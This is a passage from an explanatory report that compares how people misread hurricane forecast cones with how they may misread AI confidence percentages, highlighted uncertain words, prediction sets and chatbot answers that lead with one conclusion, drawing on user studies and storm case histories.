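The users interpreted the percentage in four ways. Some took it as the probability that the response was correct, which is what a calibrated figure should mean. Others thought it measured how much of the response was accurate, or how closely the response matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

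The closest counterpart to the size misreading is reading the confidence figure as the share of the answer that is correct. A reader who does this mistakes the probability of error for the amount of error, just as someone who thinks a 30% chance of rain means rain over 30% of the area mistakes the chance of rain for the amount of rain.

Suppose a chatbot gives a patient 20 instructions for taking a new medicine, including the dose, and labels the whole answer "85%". The table shows what the patient might reasonably do under each reading.

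| Reading of "85%" | What the patient believes | What the patient might do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that at least one instruction is wrong | Decide whether that risk is acceptable, and call a pharmacist if not |
| Share of the answer that is right | Three of the 20 instructions are wrong | Look for three mistakes, and stop after finding them |
| Fidelity to the source | The answer leaves out or changes some of what the source says | Read the source, without asking whether the source is reliable |
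| Proof of checking | The system has verified the answer | Take the medicine as instructed |

The readings also imply different numbers of mistakes. If 85% is the chance that all 20 instructions are right, and the instructions are equally reliable and independent, each has a 99.2% chance of being right (0.992^20 ≈ 0.85). The patient should then expect 0.16 mistakes. Someone who reads 85% as the share of instructions that are right expects three, more than 18 times as many.

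A misreading can therefore make people more careful than they need to be. The patient who expects three mistakes has reason to doubt the dose, since any given instruction has a 15% chance of being one of them. The misreading in the last row is the most dangerous, because that patient does no checking. The usual sources of a confidence figure don't justify this reading, because none of them involves checking the answer against outside evidence.

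The correct reading of an AI system's confidence percentage depends on how the developer produced it. Some people in New York and Berlin told Gigerenzer and colleagues that a 30% chance of rain meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected it. That is wrong about rain, but a similar interpretation would be right for a chatbot whose 85% means that 17 of 20 attempts gave the same answer. A developer could also display the percentage of an answer's claims that its source supports. The Hurricane Center publishes a definition of the cone, but users of an AI system often have no equivalent to consult.

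The interviews with eight people partly test the parallel with the size misreading on AI displays. They show that users hold these interpretations, but the sample is too small to show how common each one is. Several participants also changed their interpretation during the interview, so even a large survey that allowed one answer each might be misleading. The researchers did not observe how people used a real answer, and their later, much larger experiment measured trust and perceived accuracy rather than what participants thought the figure meant.

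Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high", because numbers seemed more exact. A few disagreed, saying that a percentage was vague if nobody explained how the system had calculated it or what it represented. The group had interpreted the same number very differently, which supports this objection.

### Averages mistaken for judgments of one case

People can also make the reverse mistake, taking a figure about many past cases for a judgment of the current one. Some of the professionals in Eastern Research Group's survey made this mistake with the cone's width, which the National Hurricane Center sets from past forecast errors. A viewer who sees that this year's cone for a Pacific hurricane is narrower than the cone for an Atlantic one may conclude that forecasters have studied both storms and are surer about the one in the Pacific.

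A developer could invite the same error by displaying a system's overall accuracy next to each answer. Imagine a tool that reads the total from an invoice. In tests it is right for 95% of typed invoices and 45% of handwritten ones, and 80% of invoices are typed. Its overall accuracy is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 45% = 85%

If the tool displays "85% accurate" beside every total, a clerk with a handwritten invoice may think that the system calculated the 85% for this page and that the total is probably right, when it is more likely to be wrong. A clerk who knows that 85% is an average can allow for the handwriting and check the total. The misreading is harmful because it gives people a reason to ignore what they know about the case.

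The line between an average and a judgment is less clear than this example suggests. Forecasters who give a 30% chance of rain are judging tomorrow's weather, but they can test that judgment only by counting how often it rained across many days with the same forecast. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that even those who define the probability as a judgment about a single day measure its accuracy this way. Every usable confidence figure is in this sense about a group of cases, and some groups resemble the case at hand more closely than others. The mistake is to assume a closer resemblance than there is. Days with a 30% forecast have something relevant in common, while the forecasts behind the cone share only an ocean basin and a lead time.

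This parallel with AI displays is only an inference from the cone. The interviews could not have revealed the error, because the percentage in the mock-ups changed from one reply to the next, as it would if it were a judgment of each reply.

### Displays without a map

The best-supported explanation of why people misread the cone's size doesn't carry over to a chat answer, because a chat answer has no map. The figure "85%" has no outline and covers no territory, so readers won't take it as a sign that something is growing.

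The more general explanations may still apply, and the weather studies conflict on how strongly. Putting temperature ranges into words nearly eliminated the error, but most Germans misread "30% chance of rain," which is also text. The difference may arise because a temperature range is in degrees, so readers at least know what kind of thing it describes, while a bare percentage could be a share of almost anything. If so, "85% confident" is more like the rain forecast than the cone, and the rain studies are the better guide to how people will misread it.

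Some AI displays use space or color, which makes them more like the cone. A bar filled to 85% looks like a download progress bar, which could lead people to think that 85% of the answer is right. Highlighting may be riskier. Joslyn and Savelli describe a 2019 study in which professional forecasters looked at a chart where stronger color meant a higher probability of rain, and a third of them thought it meant more rain. If a chatbot marks its less certain words in darker red, users could similarly mistake the darkest words for the most important ones, or for known errors. Both risks are inferred from other graphics, not from tests of AI displays.

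Ranges can be ambiguous even in a sentence. If someone asks a chatbot how warm Lisbon will be on a day in May and it replies "between 15 and 23°C", the range could express uncertainty about the afternoon high or give the night's low and the day's high. If it means the first and a traveler assumes the second, they may pack for a 15°C night, though the chatbot gave no forecast for the night.

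## Treating what lies outside the marked region as safe

Assuming that a town outside the cone is safe is a boundary misreading. A traveler makes the same mistake by ruling out 26°C after reading "between 15 and 23°C", even if they correctly take the range as uncertainty about the afternoon high. In the 2019 survey of Floridians, 48% of respondents wrongly agreed that areas outside the cone were not predicted to be damaged, but guessing could explain that figure. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers placed towns on either side of the cone's edge and asked people whether to evacuate them.

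### How an edge turns a gradual risk into two categories

The chance that a storm's center will pass over a town falls steadily with the town's distance from the centerline. Suppose sideways forecast errors are normally distributed and each edge of the cone is one standard deviation from the centerline, so that about two-thirds of outcomes fall between the edges. The table compares four towns on a straight coast.

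| Distance from the centerline | Position | Chance of a direct hit, relative to a town on the centerline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Middle of the cone | 100% |
| 0.9 standard deviations | Just inside the edge | 67% |
| 1.1 standard deviations | Just outside the edge | 55% |
| 2 standard deviations | Well outside | 14% |

The storm's center is more than four-fifths as likely to hit the town just outside the cone as the town just inside. The edge lies between them only because the Hurricane Center chose two-thirds coverage, and a 90% cone would include both. Wind and surge reach well beyond the center, so the risk of harm falls even more gradually.

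Many viewers replace this gradual decline with two categories, a tendency psychologists call the containment effect. Jessica Witt, a psychologist at Colorado State University, said in a 2021 Medical Xpress article that people like to put things in "binary buckets", such as at risk and not at risk, and that the cone's well-defined boundary encourages this.

### Cones compared with moving tracks

Witt, Benjamin Clegg and their colleagues compared the cone with an ensemble display in which small squares move across the map, each following one possible track. In most of their experiments, participants saw a storm about 12 hours from the coast and decided whether to evacuate a town. The researchers warned them that a hurricane would do costly damage to a town they had not evacuated, and that an unnecessary evacuation would waste money.

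Witt, Clegg and colleagues, in *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, gave this task to 40 students in Colorado, 11 of whom saw only the moving tracks. Some towns were near the center of the forecast, and others were just inside or just outside the edge of the cone. Students evacuated fewer of the towns just outside than of those just inside. In the researchers' statistical model, the drop was about 27 percentage points with the cone and 9 with the moving tracks. The instructions stated that the cone contained 67% of the predicted paths, so students could have worked out that a third lay outside it.

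Witt and Clegg (2021), in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, then placed some towns much farther out. Whether students saw the cone or moving tracks, they evacuated about 95% of the towns well inside the cone. Beyond its edge, they evacuated 8% of towns when they saw the cone and 39% when they saw the tracks. The distance at which they evacuated half the towns was just past the edge with the cone, but farther out, where only a few tracks ran, with the moving tracks. Only eight students took part, although each judged more than 200 towns and the difference was large.

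In another of their experiments, 15 students set the size of an evacuation zone along the coast. When the forecast was most certain and the cone was 70 miles wide, they made the zone about 27 miles wider with the moving tracks than with the cone. When the cone was 140 miles wide, the difference was about 11 miles.

Movement seems to matter little. The 39 students who saw possible tracks both as moving squares and as ordinary lines evacuated towns at similar rates with each. Witt, Labe and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories*, also found that moving tracks made people see more risk beyond the cone's boundary. How much risk they saw depended partly on the density of the tracks.

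These decisions had no correct answers because the instructions did not give the cost of an evacuation or a hurricane. Evacuating 39% of the outer towns therefore isn't necessarily better than evacuating 8%. The moving tracks also had a drawback. In the experiment with 40 students, participants evacuated 94% of central towns when they saw the cone but only 72% when they saw the tracks.

A sharp drop at the edge doesn't prove a misreading either, because a yes-or-no decision needs a cutoff. An emergency manager with a limited budget might evacuate every town inside the cone and none outside it, while knowing that towns outside are also at risk.

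A better test is to vary the cone's width and see whether people's cutoff stays at the edge. A wide cone spreads the same two-thirds chance over more coast, so a town at its edge is less likely to take a direct hit than one at the edge of a narrow cone. People weighing the risk to each town should therefore put their cutoff closer to the centerline, relative to the cone's width, when the cone is wide.

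Witt, Clegg and colleagues, in *The Impact of Familiarity on Visualizations of Spatial Uncertainty*, compared 22 students in Colorado with 20 in Pensacola, Florida. The Colorado students moved their cutoff in this way, but the Florida students kept theirs at the cone's edge, whatever its width. Overall, the Florida students evacuated 78% of the towns inside the cone and left 79% of those outside it alone, even though they had been told that hazardous conditions could occur outside the cone. With the moving tracks, both groups evacuated towns farther from the forecast path.

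The Florida students also had reason to distrust the cone's edge. About six months earlier, Pensacola was inside the cone as Hurricane Sally approached the Gulf Coast. By the next morning the city was just outside it, and it was inside again after the storm slowed and turned north. Sally came ashore about 30 miles west of Pensacola, with its strongest winds on the city's side, and the university closed its campus for 10 days.

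Witt and colleagues suggest that people who have lived through many false alarms may be more reluctant to order an evacuation. That could explain why the Florida students' cutoff was closer to the forecast path than the Colorado students' was, but not why it stayed at the cone's edge whether the cone was wide or narrow. The Florida students probably used the edge itself to decide, though a sample of 20 students from one university can't show how common this is in Florida.

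### Why a threatened town can appear to leave the danger area

Forecasts are more accurate at short lead times, so the cone around a given stretch of coast narrows as a storm approaches. A town inside the cone can therefore end up outside it even if the forecast path stays the same. Setzer (2022), in *The Hurricane Cone of Confusion*, argues that people take this to mean their risk is falling, even when the forecast path is shifting toward them.

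The town in the earlier example, 80 nautical miles east of the forecast path, shows how misleading this can be. The table again assumes that tropical-storm-force winds extend 120 nautical miles from the center. It also assumes that forecast errors are normally distributed and equally likely in every direction.

| | 72 hours ahead | 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the town | Inside the cone | Outside the cone |
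| Chance that the center passes within 20 nautical miles | 12% | 1% |
| Chance of tropical-storm-force winds | 73% | 94% |

The narrower cone correctly shows that the center is now unlikely to hit the town. But the same gain in accuracy raises the chance that the storm will pass close enough for its winds to reach the town. If the forecast path had also shifted 30 nautical miles toward the town, the chance of strong winds would be even higher, and the town would still be outside the cone.

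Being near the edge may also reassure people. Fort Myers, close to where Hurricane Ian came ashore, was inside the cone in every forecast, though sometimes only at its edge. Cedar Key, nearly 200 miles away, was also inside the cone until the day before landfall, and it saw few effects. Setzer reports early indications that people in Fort Myers thought the edge meant less risk and may have put off evacuating. Setzer gives no survey figures for Fort Myers, so the effect is plausible but unmeasured.

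Villavicencio and colleagues tested an AI tool that lets users choose how uncertain a word must be before the tool highlights it. Raising this threshold removes highlights from words that are no more reliable than before, and users might then treat those words as safe, as some people treat places outside the cone. This is an inference from the cone, because the researchers did not test how users interpreted the change.

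### Highlighted words

When part of an answer is highlighted, readers may assume that the rest is correct. The closest evidence so far comes from Villavicencio and colleagues, who gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from a chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. All lived in the United States, most had a bachelor's degree or higher, and none worked in medicine.

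One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 67% | 66% | 56% |
| Score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% | No significant change |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 67% | 65% | 32% |
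| Shaded words | 73% | 65% | No significant change |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty information, but they were no more accurate. They agreed 89% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 83% for the other group, and 57% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 52%. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly canceled out.

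This fits a boundary misreading. If people assume that unshaded words are correct, an answer with a few shaded words may look more trustworthy than the same answer with none. But the experiment doesn't prove that participants assumed this, because the researchers did not ask what they thought about the unshaded words. The shading may instead have made the chatbot seem more open about its limits. The display did have a boundary, at a threshold users could adjust, but above it, more uncertain words were shaded a darker red.

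The link clicks are evidence against a boundary misreading. If people had thought the unshaded text was already checked, they should have clicked fewer links, but the shaded-word group did not click significantly fewer than the group that saw no uncertainty information. Only four people in the shaded-word group reported not checking answers, compared with 12 in the group that saw scores for reasoning steps. Some used the shading as intended, and one said that a lot of red words made them want to double-check.

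The large fall in link clicking among people who saw step scores probably has another cause, because that display scored every step and left no unmarked region to misread. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores in place of outside checks. Similarly, one chatbot user in the earlier interviews believed that a high confidence figure meant the system had already verified its answer.

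Researchers have partly tested whether people misread highlighted words in AI displays the way they misread the cone's boundary. They have measured whether highlighting changes reliance, but not whether users think unmarked words are safe.

### How many errors a highlighter leaves unmarked

If an AI system writes a report containing 20 claims, four of them false, a highlighter might flag one false claim and two true ones. A reader who treats the 17 unflagged claims as safe would then accept three false claims.

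| | False | True | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| Unflagged claims | 3 | 14 | 17 | 18% |
| All claims | 4 | 16 | 20 | 20% |

Before the highlighting, a reader should have expected one claim in five to be false. The unflagged claims are still 18% false, so the absence of a flag is almost no reason for reassurance. If *N* is the number of claims and *F* the number that are false, and the highlighter flags *n* claims including *f* false ones, then:

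share of unflagged claims that are false = (*F* − *f*) / (*N* − *n*)

Even a perfect highlighter that could flag only three claims would leave one of the four errors unmarked.

The highlighter is still useful, because checking the three claims it flags finds one error, as many as checking five claims at random would find on average. But it could do harm by leading people to check less. A reader who checks only the three flagged claims finds one error, when checking 10 at random would have found two on average.

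Better detectors leave fewer errors in the unflagged text, but still a substantial number. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that scores the uncertainty of each claim in a chatbot's answer. Five people checked 2,000 claims by the open-weight model Qwen3-14B against outside sources and found 18.6% of them wrong. Removing the 20% of claims that the system scored as most uncertain reduced the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. Flagging that 20% would therefore leave about eight wrong claims among every 80 unflagged ones, or about 45% of all the errors.

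Those errors are especially hard to catch when a model repeats them consistently. Zhang and colleagues trained the system to predict how often a model would contradict a claim across 20 answers to the same question. If the model makes the same false claim every time, that claim counts as certain in the training data, so the system is likely to leave it unmarked.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a person who sees a partly highlighted answer may reasonably conclude that the rest has been checked. They advise designers to avoid visual conventions that suggest this. The warning is an inference, because they tested the detector's accuracy and not how people used its highlights.

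### Earlier evidence from programmers

A study of highlighted code came closer to testing what people do with unmarked text. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct code that OpenAI's Codex model had written in 2022. Today's models are far better at programming, but people's responses to highlights may have changed less.

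One version of the tool highlighted tokens (short pieces of code) that other programmers had often changed when correcting the same code. Programmers left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when the tool highlighted nothing. This looks like a boundary misreading, as if programmers trusted unmarked code more when other code nearby was marked.

But the comparison isn't fair. The tool highlighted the tokens that most needed changing, so the rest were more likely to be correct in the first place. The paper's other figures allow a rough correction. They imply that the tool highlighted about 23% of tokens, and programmers who saw no highlights kept 53.5% of those same tokens. If *x* is the share of the remaining tokens that they kept, then:

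0.23 × 53.5% + 0.77 × *x* = 79.3%

This gives *x* ≈ 87%, almost exactly the share that programmers kept when the other tokens were highlighted. Highlighting therefore seems to have made programmers more likely to change the marked code but not more trusting of the unmarked code. The estimate is approximate because the mix of programming tasks differed somewhat between the groups.

In one task the tool highlighted a single stray "0". Deleting it made the code pass the tests that participants could run, but the code still failed in one unusual case. Three of nine programmers who saw this highlight missed the remaining error, as did two of 11 who saw no highlights. Those who missed it with the highlight submitted their code sooner on average, after 6.8 minutes instead of 7.5. They may have stopped looking after fixing the marked error, but the groups are too small to be sure.

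### Answer sets and ranges

An AI system can also give a list of possible answers, which researchers call a prediction set. They can adjust the length of the list to reach a chosen coverage. With 90% coverage, the true answer is missing from about one list in ten. A reader who ruled out every answer not on the list would be making a boundary misreading.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested prediction sets with 2,751 people who identified what was in images. Participants did better when they had to choose a label from the system's set than when they could choose any label.

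This result suggests that people do not automatically rule out answers the system omits. If everyone had kept to the set anyway, letting them leave it should have made little difference. Participants seem to have chosen outside labels too often, which is the opposite of a boundary misreading. But the overall result doesn't show what they did when the set was wrong, and some may have trusted it then despite seeing a better answer. So the parallel has been partly tested on AI displays, and the evidence so far is mostly against it.

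Image labeling also lacks what makes the cone's edge dangerous, because one wrong label usually does no more harm than another. Suppose a medical chatbot says a patient's headache is probably a migraine or a tension headache, a set with 98% coverage. The remaining 2% might include meningitis. A reader who rules out meningitis will usually be right, but the rare mistake could be fatal. The chatbot chose its list by probability alone, just as the Hurricane Center draws the cone without considering how much harm a storm could do outside it.

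People may make the same error with ranges. If an AI system estimates that a repair will cost between $400 and $700, with 90% coverage, a homeowner may set aside $700 and think that covers the worst case. If half of the misses are on the high side, one repair in 20 will cost more than $700, and the range doesn't show whether the bill would be $720 or $3,000. The idea that people would treat an AI system's range as a firm limit is only an inference from the cone, which many Floridians thought showed every possible path.

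### Warnings on only some answers

When a chatbot adds a warning to some answers, users may think that the answers without one are reliable, just as people may think that places outside the hurricane cone are safe. Researchers have studied a similar problem in news, where fact-checkers can label only some false stories.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested for this problem using warnings on false headlines. In the first experiment, with 5,271 people, putting warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. The second asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, participants would have considered sharing about 30% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16% for those but rose to 36% for the other false headlines.

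The implied truth effect doesn't always appear. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" labels made people less likely to believe the labeled headlines but did not change how accurate unlabeled ones seemed. The effect may be small, or it may depend on how many headlines carry labels and what people think the labels mean.

Trusting something more because it has no warning can be rational. If fact-checkers label some of the false stories and few of the true ones, an unlabeled story is more likely to be true than it would be if nobody had checked. Pennycook and colleagues showed this with a formal model. In the example with 20 claims, the lack of a flag justifies lowering the expected error rate from 20% to 18%, but lowering it much further is a mistake.

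In the second experiment, another group saw "verified" labels on some true headlines. This group would have shared about 27% of the unlabeled false headlines, slightly fewer than the group that saw no labels. Once some headlines were marked as verified, a missing label more clearly meant that nobody had checked the story.

Applying this to chatbots is an inference from news headlines, and the effect could plausibly be stronger or weaker there. Readers know that fact-checkers can't review every story, but they may assume that a chatbot assesses all of its own answers. If it does, a missing warning is evidence that the answer scored above some threshold. But users usually can't find out what that threshold is, and a high enough score doesn't mean that anyone checked the answer against an outside source.

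## Attending only to the most likely outcome

Hurricane Charley in 2004 is the standard example of a centerline misreading, in which people act on the most likely outcome and neglect the others. Hurricane Ian in 2022 is often cited as another, but the evidence for Ian is more mixed.

### Hurricane Charley

For most of Charley's life, forecasters expected its center to reach Florida near Tampa Bay. At about 1 p.m. on August 13, they moved the forecast landfall south to Charlotte Harbor. Less than three hours later, the storm came ashore near Cayo Costa, an island west of Fort Myers, with winds of about 150 mph. It then devastated Punta Gorda and Port Charlotte.

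The landfall area had been inside the cone for almost four days and under a hurricane warning for almost 23 hours, according to the National Weather Service's *Hurricane Charley, August 9-15, 2004* (2006). The track forecast was also better than the missed landfall suggests. Charley was running up the coast, and for such a storm a small sideways error moves the landfall a long way:

shift along the coast = sideways error / sin(angle between track and coast)

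If a storm approaches a straight coast at 20 degrees, an error of 30 miles moves the landfall by about 88 miles. At a right angle, the same error would move it by only 30.

About two weeks after the storm, Betty Morrow, a social scientist on the assessment team, interviewed around 100 people in the Fort Myers and Punta Gorda areas. More than 90% said they had heard that the hurricane would hit Tampa and not them, until it was too late to do anything. The Weather Service concluded that many people had focused on the forecast track, not the cone.

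The interviews are better evidence of what people heard than of how they read a map. The assessment doesn't report how many had seen the cone, or how many had left home or boarded up their windows. Someone who heard a newscaster say "Tampa" may have correctly understood a broadcast that left out the other outcomes. Steve Jerve, chief meteorologist at a Tampa television station, blamed the graphic, saying that forecasters try to explain the error in the tracks but viewers "see the graphic on the air and just focus on that".

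Residents also had other reasons to feel unprepared. Forecasters had expected a Category 2 or 3 hurricane, but Charley strengthened to Category 4 just before landfall. In the last six hours, its eye wobbled on radar, and some local forecasters and emergency managers began adjusting the forecast track without official word from the Hurricane Center.

The day before, Lee County, which includes Fort Myers and Cayo Costa, was expecting a glancing blow, with landfall forecast about 90 miles north. According to a National Weather Service newsletter, one of the agency's staff told county officials that a slight change in the track could put any part of southwest Florida at risk, and that they should stand ready. This warning conveyed the same uncertainty as the cone but also told officials what to do about it.

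### Hurricane Ian

Eighteen years later, Ian also came ashore at Cayo Costa. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Ian* found that the official forecasts were consistently too far west, though the cone contained the landfall site in every advisory. The Miami Herald's *Folks misunderstand hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty,’ study shows. Time for a change?* (2022) recounts that in the five days before landfall, the centerline moved as far north as the Florida Panhandle and then back south. Two days before landfall, the line still pointed well north of Tampa.

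Reyes (2022), in *Most of Florida's Lee County wasn't in the cone*, found that most of the county was outside the cone three days before Ian's landfall. A resident who felt safe might therefore have misread either the line near Tampa or the edge of the cone, and it is hard to tell afterwards which. Ian was almost 500 miles wide, and James Franklin, a former chief of forecasting at the Hurricane Center, told WRVO (2022) that being in or out of the cone "shouldn't have been a part of anybody's decision-making".

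County officials left a better record of their decisions than residents did. The table draws on Lee County's *Hurricane Ian After-Action Report* (2023).

| Time | Peak surge forecast for the county | What the county did |
|---|---|---|
| September 26, 7 p.m. | 4 to 7 feet | Had declared an emergency, but had not ordered anyone to leave |
| September 27, 7 to 8:45 a.m. | 5 to 10 feet | Ordered people in evacuation zones A and B to leave |
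| September 27, 1:45 p.m. | 8 to 12 feet | Added parts of zone C |
| September 28, 11 a.m. | 12 to 18 feet | Had told people to shelter where they were |

The hurricane made landfall at 3:05 p.m. on September 28, 32 hours after the first evacuation order. The surge reached 10 to 15 feet at Fort Myers Beach and killed 41 people in Florida, 36 of them in Lee County.

The county held off while the centerline pointed toward Tampa Bay, but officials may not have misread the centerline, because the surge forecast also depended on the track. The National Hurricane Center raised its surge forecast for Fort Myers Beach from 4–7 feet to 8–12 feet as the forecast track shifted south. An official who ignored the cone and looked only at the surge forecast would still have seen a much smaller threat on Monday evening than on Tuesday afternoon.

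Officials can also choose to wait. The county ordered more than 450,000 people to leave, and forecasts improve as a storm gets closer, so officials have a reason to delay an order that may prove unnecessary. Lee County says the timing followed its existing plans. WUSF's *Did Lee County’s 'Just-in-Time' evacuation protocol for Hurricane Ian cost lives?* (2022) raises the possibility that those plans were the problem.

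Public shelters had room for more than 34,000 people and took in about 6,000. That doesn't show how many residents stayed home, because people who evacuate often go to hotels or relatives. Worried by the low numbers, county leaders asked police, fire and local officials on the barrier islands to drive around and urge anyone still there to reconsider. The Miami Herald concluded that nobody can know how many of the dead had stayed because they misunderstood the risk, because the orders came late, or because they couldn't afford to leave.

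### Taking the line off the map

In 2009 the Hurricane Center removed the centerline from the default view of the graphic on its website, though viewers can still switch it on, according to Eastern Research Group. The change does not seem to have solved the problem. After Hurricane Matthew in 2016, an assessment published in 2017 by NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, found that the public and the agency's partners, such as emergency managers and the media, "continue to focus on the 'skinny black line'".

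Matthew is also a clearer case of people acting on the line. Two days before the storm's closest approach to the Carolinas, the forecast track shifted east, away from the coast. Partners in North Carolina told the assessors that they eased off ("took our feet off the gas") and then had to rush when the track shifted back. The official track forecasts for Matthew were more accurate than the five-year average at every lead time, so an unusually bad forecast wasn't to blame.

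Some of NOAA's partners read more detail into the forecast track line than it contained. Beyond 72 hours, the forecast points were a day apart, and the line only connected them. These partners told NOAA that the long segments made planning harder when the track stayed close to the coast.

The change may have done so little partly because the map still marked the forecast positions, which viewers can join by eye. WSVN in Miami also kept the line on television until November 2022, when confusion over Ian prompted its forecasters to replace the line with shading for the expected winds, which extended far outside the cone. Many users also like the line. In an Eastern Research Group survey, professionals rated its effectiveness at 72 out of 100, compared with 62 for the cone.

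However, NOAA's assessors interviewed people after one storm and had no comparable measurement from before 2009, so people may still fixate on the line, but less than they once did.

### An experiment in which the line helped

If the centerline makes people complacent, those who live far from it should prepare less when they can see the line. *Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response* (Meyer, Broad and colleagues, 2013) describes a web-based simulation that could test this. As a hurricane approached, participants in a virtual living room could look for news on television or radio, in newspapers and online, hear what neighbors thought, and say what they would do to protect themselves.

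People who saw forecast graphics with the track line prepared more than those who saw only the cone. This was true even of people living far from the predicted path, according to Eastern Research Group's summary. Misreading the track line should have harmed those people most. The result fits Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that students gave about the same strike probabilities with or without the line.

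A line may make a storm seem more real than a pale shape does. It may also matter that most preparations don't depend on where the storm goes. Boarding up windows and storing water are useful whether the center passes over the house or 60 miles away, so a person who thinks only about the likeliest track can still do the right things. Evacuation is different because it depends on whether the surge will reach the house. The simulation also recorded what people intended to do in an imaginary storm.

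These experiments give good reason to doubt that the drawn line is the main problem. People can focus only on the most likely outcome without a line, as those in Fort Myers did when they heard "Tampa".

### Many tracks instead of one

An ensemble display seems an obvious remedy because it has no single line for viewers to focus on. Padilla and colleagues had already found that these displays reduce the size misreading, and they ran two more experiments to test whether the individual tracks cause a different error.

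In the first, 43 students saw a map of possible tracks with two oil rigs about 100 kilometers apart, and judged which would suffer more damage. One rig always lay on a track and the other did not. The tracks were only a sample of the routes the storm could take, so whether one crossed a particular rig was a matter of chance. The risk depended on how densely the tracks ran in the area, so the rig nearer the center of the forecast was always the better choice.

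By the researchers' statistical model, students chose the nearer rig 99.7% of the time when it lay on a track, but only 64% of the time when the farther rig did. The second experiment repeated the task with 35 students, who could also answer that the damage would be equal. The table gives the raw trial counts, some of which I calculated from the published totals.

| Answer | Nearer rig on a track | Farther rig on a track |
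|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nearer rig | 676 | 384 |
| First experiment: farther rig | 12 | 304 |
| Second experiment: nearer rig | 480 | 182 |
| Second experiment: farther rig | 1 | 238 |
| Second experiment: equal damage | 79 | 140 |

The effect is larger in the raw counts than in the model. In the first experiment, students chose the nearer rig in 56% of the trials in which the farther one lay on a track, compared with the model's estimate of 64%. In the second, they chose the farther rig more often. The model estimates how a typical student would answer, while the counts pool everyone's answers.

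Neither experiment included trials in which both rigs lay between tracks. Students might sometimes have chosen the farther rig in those trials too, so we can't attribute the whole difference between the columns to the tracks. The track and the distance favored the same rig in one column but different rigs in the other. Still, students chose the farther rig in 1 of 560 trials when no track ran through it and in 238 of 560 when one did, which is hard to explain unless the tracks influenced their choices.

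An ensemble display draws many possible storm tracks, and people can anchor on any of them. Padilla and colleagues suggest that people might take precautions if a track crosses their own town and worry less if none does. They recommend ensemble displays for judging areas or overall patterns, but advise caution in using them when people have to decide about a single location.

### An AI answer that leads with one conclusion

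A chatbot can produce something like a centerline simply by the order of its sentences. Suppose someone describes a sore, swollen calf, and the system's estimates, which are invented here and assumed to be well calibrated, are these:

| Possible cause | Chance | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 45% | Rest the leg |
| Blood clot in a deep vein | 30% | Get an ultrasound scan promptly, because the clot can travel to the lungs and kill |
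| Something else | 25% | Depends on the cause |

The chatbot might reply that this is most likely a muscle strain, give three paragraphs on resting the leg, and end by noting that a clot is also possible. Every sentence would be accurate, but the leading diagnosis is still probably wrong. If 100 people with these symptoms acted on it alone, 30 of them would have an untreated clot.

The decision about the scan doesn't depend on which diagnosis is likelier. If a scan would reliably find a clot, it is worth having when

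chance of a clot × harm of missing it > cost of the scan

With a 30% chance of a clot, the scan is worthwhile if missing one is more than about 3.3 times as bad as the cost and trouble of being scanned, and it is far worse than that. The calculation doesn't use the 45%. Even if the chance of a strain were 90% and the chance of a clot 5%, the scan would be worthwhile as long as missing a clot was more than 20 times as bad as being scanned.

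A confidence percentage on the leading answer wouldn't fix this. "Muscle strain (45% confident)" shows that the answer may well be wrong, but not what else might be true. The same label would fit a case with a 54% chance of a harmless tendon injury and a 1% chance of a clot. The cone is more informative in this respect because it at least shows where else the storm's center might go.

Leading with the most likely answer is fine for many questions. If someone asks when a lighthouse opened and every wrong date is equally harmless, the most probable date is the best answer. Leading with the most likely answer becomes a problem when a less likely outcome is much worse and calls for a different action. The result from the simulated living room is little comfort here because storm preparations help on almost any track, while resting a leg does nothing to treat a clot.

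A chatbot could instead begin by telling the user to get the leg scanned today, because a clot is a real possibility even though a strain is the most likely cause. The Weather Service employee did much the same by telling Lee County to stand ready. The claims that readers of AI answers stop at the first conclusion and that putting the action first would help them are inferences from the hurricane evidence.

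### Interfaces that show several answers

Some interfaces could show several sampled answers to the same question, the chatbot's equivalent of an ensemble display. Suppose the system gives five separate replies about the sore calf, each naming one cause, and names the causes as often as their estimated chances. The chance that none of the five mentions a clot is

0.70^5 ≈ 17%

so about one user in six would see no sign of the dangerous possibility. With three replies, it would be about one in three. There is also roughly a one-in-four chance that a clot appears more often than a strain among the five, so two people with identical symptoms could come away with opposite ideas of which is likelier.

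In the oil-rig experiments, students seized on a track that crossed a rig. Someone who already fears a clot may likewise seize on the one reply that names it, and someone who hopes for a strain may seize on a reassuring reply. Text could also introduce a bias that a map doesn't, because people have to read the replies in some order and may give the first one extra weight.

These problems don't make showing several answers worse than showing one, since a person who sees two diagnoses at least knows that there are two. Padilla and colleagues' distinction between patterns and points suggests showing a count of diagnoses over more samples, such as "strain 9, clot 6, other causes 5". This would convey the pattern without making any single reply so prominent.

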